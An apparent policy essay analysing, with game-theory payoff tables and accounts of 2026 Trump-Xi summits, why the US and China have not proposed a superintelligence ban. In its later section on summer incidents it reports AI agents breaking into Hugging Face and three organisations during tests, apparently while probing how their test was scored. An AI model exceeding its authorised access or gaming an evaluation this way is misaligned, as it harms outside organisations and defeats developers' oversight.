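A ban would have to start with the United States and China, and by the end of November 2026 neither government had proposed one. Even a government that would prefer that nobody built superintelligence can have reasons to refuse a ban. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a simple way to explain those reasons.

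### What each side gains by racing

In the table below, each government either races or holds back. The first number in each cell is the result for the United States, and the second is China's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), racing raises the United States' result from 3 to 4 if China holds back, and from 0 to 1 if China races. China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

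The incentives change if superintelligence might destroy the country that builds it. Suppose that if either or both countries race, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves each with a payoff of −10. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 1.2 |
| United States races | 1.2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

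Neither government now wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. But a government that expects its rival to race would still race too, because it would get −1.2 by racing and −2 by holding back. A government needs less confidence in its rival's restraint when disaster seems more likely. With these numbers, it should hold back if it sees at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will too. If the chance of disaster were only 10 per cent, that threshold would rise to 69 per cent. If it were below about 7 per cent, a government would do better to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

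Inspections can replace some of that trust, even in the first table. A government that complies gets 3, one that cheats without being caught gets 4, and one that is caught gets 1, because its rival starts racing too. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average. That is less than the 3 from complying if d is greater than one third. The secret team at the weather laboratory, with a 33 per cent chance of exposure in a year, would be almost exactly at this limit.

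Leaders who expect more from winning are harder to deter. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump repeated in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. If successful cheating would bring lasting dominance worth 10, inspectors need a better than 78 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and they have to do so before the cheat finishes.

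Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a different choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The teams in their model cannot stop developing AI. Each decides only how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest ability minus precautions wins, and the more precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to be safe. In this model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own.

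In a simple model of a race between two teams, each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, the winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's ability, each does best to set its precautions at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both abilities are known to both teams, the leader can set its precautions only as high as its lead and still win, because the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster and will drop all its precautions to overtake. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

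Open releases let CAISI measure how close a Chinese model is to American ones. This makes officials less likely to act on a false rumour, but it also shows an anxious leader in the race how little room it has for caution. Inspectors under a ban would try to find out whether a rival was training forbidden models at all. That information makes it safer to hold back, and the race model leaves it out because its teams cannot stop.

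### Obstacles on both sides

The second payoff table depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is, and they disagree. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10 to 25 per cent). Trump gave no figure, but told other leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Someone who talks this way probably sees a risk to manage, and would need to think a disaster much more likely before giving up a lead.

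For Washington, the biggest drawback of a ban is giving up its lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that American laboratories are the best defence against Chinese models, which he blamed for every AI-based attack. But in the best-known attack of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trump's objection is partly about money. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

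China, by contrast, would worry that a ban would lock in the American lead. A ban signed in late 2026 would let American companies keep Fable 5.2, which is well ahead of the best Chinese open model, and the United States would keep most of the chips. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in China Watch, a Los Angeles Times supplement that carries Chinese state media. He was describing relations in general, but an agreement that kept China in second place would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

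If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to pull away, a ban would be better for them than losing the race, even though it would keep China in second place. The draft would also usually let members buy chips from one another, so China could accept limits on training in return for the United States lifting its export controls. Washington has so far moved away from such a bargain. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was ordering few H200s while it developed its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

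The November rule on renting chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese official who hears Americans propose a slowdown in the same week as new chip controls has some reason to suspect that the slowdown is aimed at China.

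Both sides also have recent reasons to see inspectors as spies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. Spying allegations connected with Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless", overshadowed the preparations for Shenzhen. An American president would have to explain to Congress why Chinese inspectors should be allowed into American data centres after the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI.

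Armed forces also want the technology. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would let both countries keep the small models that steer drones, but it would stop them from training better general models for planning and hacking. Those models are probably harder to give up because each country fears the other's.

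Domestic politics makes a treaty difficult even for a willing president, because 67 of the 100 US senators would have to approve it. Some members of Congress want a treaty. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it "can't wait until 2027". But Congress has not even passed two much milder bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI. Xi does not need to win a vote, but his government has made the use of AI in factories central to its growth plans.

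Other countries may resist too. India prefers flexible rules to strict, uniform international ones, according to The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi proposed a shared open-source community and cloud platform as an alternative to expensive Western systems. Under a ban, he could share existing models but not better ones. He would also have to explain to the other BRICS governments why the two countries with the best AI had decided to stop everyone else from catching up.

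### The talks before Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments, and the long-term prospects for cooperation were "promising".

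Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only AI commitments that both governments have published. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, has nearly the same wording, but it sets the next exchange for "by November" and calls the technology "super intelligence", a term it says the two leaders agreed to use. The Chinese list uses "AI" and does not mention that agreement.

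The similar wording suggests that officials negotiated these sentences together, which makes them more reliable than either leader's remarks. But neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

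After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried it out. If such agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, the American government might have had nothing to report for the first week, during which China might have blamed it for the attack. A useful channel between the two governments would therefore need rules for suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, and companies would need to tell their governments quickly.

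The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue, including ways to test advanced models before release, ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and direct alerts about serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

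In the race model, the effect of sharing information about testing depends on what the two sides share. American officials could explain how to check whether a model will deceive its operators, which could help Chinese laboratories make their own models safer. But if the two sides exchanged test scores for their unreleased models, each would learn exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Bessent spoke of "best practices", which sounds more like sharing testing methods than scores.

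### Shenzhen, 19 November

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches in Shenzhen. Xi said the United States and China should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*, reported that Xi had said much the same in Washington, where he also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

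Xi did not propose a limit on AI development, though his words sound closer to those of people who want a ban. "Under human control" can mean anything from a switch on a robot to a halt in training. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the previous day he had praised the large numbers of AI models and start-ups that were emerging.

Trump's position was also less simple than his speech suggested. On the same day he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails don't bind anyone until they are defined. On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".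 These remarks are compatible with his speech if he would accept a few rules that Washington and Beijing set together but no international regulator.

The understanding on military AI rests on Bessent's statement to CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

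Even Bessent's version contains two rules. The first covers every military decision involving AI, including a drone's choice of route. The second covers only major actions, so it would let the same drone fire by itself in a skirmish. Liao supports an understanding of this kind but worries that commanders under pressure will simply follow the machine's recommendations. A rule requiring human involvement would not prevent this, because an officer could comply by approving every recommendation within two seconds.

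In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in writing. The new understanding covers far more weapons but is much less firm than that precedent.

| Reported outcome | Who announced it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Meeting and exchanging views |
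| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Setting it up, with no published rules for its use |
| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Trump, in interviews and to reporters | Nothing yet defined |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, on television | Unclear, with no published text |
| Action plan for overall relations | Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) | Drawing up a plan |

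### Chinese views on slowing down

Beijing's stated objections are mostly about who would have to slow down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and blocs that obstruct other countries' development. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran.

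These statements are compatible with a ban that treats every country alike. MIRI's draft, however, would give vetoes only to the United States and China. China might like having a veto but would find it hard to defend this arrangement to the developing countries it claims to speak for.

Chinese officials present safety as a condition of progress. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison supports testing and emergency controls more than a halt that might last for decades, since the purpose of good brakes in his example is to let people drive faster.

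Chinese scientists disagree among themselves. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and several Chinese colleagues met Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing. Their joint statement proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to one purpose of MIRI's draft, which is to stop development before AI can automate AI research.

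Others doubt that the danger is near. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that today's large language models will not lead to general intelligence. If he is right, a ban on large training runs would have large drawbacks and do little to reduce the danger. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in Paris in February 2025 that open-source development is safer because more people can find and fix problems, which is the opposite of MIRI's view. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI.

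Scholars of foreign policy tend to see AI as one part of a larger relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that officials should now carry out the leaders' existing understandings. He Weiwen, a researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, wanted Washington to deal with the harm done by its new chip rules. Global Times is a state newspaper, so these views are probably close to the government's. They suggest that Beijing would want relief from chip controls before discussing anything as ambitious as a ban.

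No American president has offered China a verifiable halt, so this evidence does not prove how Chinese leaders would respond to one. The public record supports only the claim that China objects to limits that others write and that leave it behind. That is weaker than the assumption, common among advocates of an American race, that China would refuse.

### Pressure to slow down

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in 2026 came from the companies in the race. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow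 down.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded much more worried than Zuckerberg had. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field, according to VOA. Wang, who had co-written the proposal in 2025 for mutual sabotage of AI projects, called on researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not call for a ban.

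A slower pace is also a much smaller demand than a ban. Companies that pace themselves still build more capable models, and the leaders keep their lead. Anthropic, for example, had released Fable 5.2 by late November. Critics can fairly suspect that leading companies favour rules that also hold back their competitors, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before anyone else had to. Amodei's third step matters most here because the United States would lose its lead within months if it slowed down without China. People who want a slower pace at home therefore have a reason to support talks abroad.

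The summer's incidents gave these appeals more force. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in September. Nobody died, and the outside testers at METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Still, the agents did something their developers had not intended, and the developers did not notice the scale of it in time.

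In the payoff tables, such incidents raise both governments' estimates of the chance of disaster. They also show that a company can stop a large training run at short notice, which critics of a ban sometimes call unrealistic. But OpenAI stopped voluntarily and chose when to restart, and its competitors kept going. The incidents can also be used to argue for racing. If agents can carry out attacks like this one, a government may want better agents than its rival's, as Bessent does.

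### A path in stages

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Appendix C of their draft therefore describes how to move in stages from today's situation to the full agreement. This way, neither government has to trust the other with everything at once, and each stage gives officials some evidence about how the other side behaves before they risk more.

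The draft's parts suggest much of the order, since inspectors have to find the chips before they can monitor them, and monitor them before they can check compliance with a limit. The table compares such a sequence with the talks so far.

| Step | What it makes possible | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the risks | A shared view of what to prevent | Both governments agreed to a dialogue |
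| Warn each other of incidents | Less danger of mistaken retaliation | Agreed, without published rules |
| Compare ways of testing models | Common measures of dangerous abilities | Bessent expected this |
| Declare and count AI chips | Knowing what to inspect | Not in either published list |
| Monitor how chips are used | Checking a limit | Not in either published list |
| Limit training | The ban's main effect | Trump opposes rules that would "control or stifle" AI |
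| Restrict research and enforce the rules on others | Making the limit last | Not in either published list |

The current talks resemble the first three steps, although the third is only something an American official expects to happen. These steps would be useful even without a ban, so they do not show that either government is moving towards one. For example, two countries that intended to race each other on AI for another twenty years would still want to know when an attack on a power grid was an accident.

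The fourth step would be a much better sign, because each government would have to make a concession by revealing where its computing power is, and this information has little use except to check limits of some kind. The United States already collects part of it through its export rules, but it does so alone, to keep chips from China. To begin an agreement this way, it would have to accept a similar count of its own chips.

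Cold War diplomacy gives a rough idea of how long the later steps might take. Berkowitz notes that some observers compare the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. American and Soviet inspectors did not begin visiting each other's missile sites until 1988, 25 years later. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If inspections took as long to arrange this time, they would begin about two decades after those dates.

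The same history shows that governments can move quickly after a scare. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, although they had been negotiating over tests for years. Scher and colleagues want a detailed text ready in case another scare creates an opening. They also warn that waiting is risky, because chips may spread, the supply chain may become less concentrated, and AI may begin to speed up its own development. A staged path is easier to start than a complete treaty, but each stage takes up time in which a ban could still work.

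Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, that meeting seems likely to settle the proposed tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. For AI, the most useful result would be a modest step, either a written definition of the guardrails or of the military understanding, or rules for when each side must use the incident channel.
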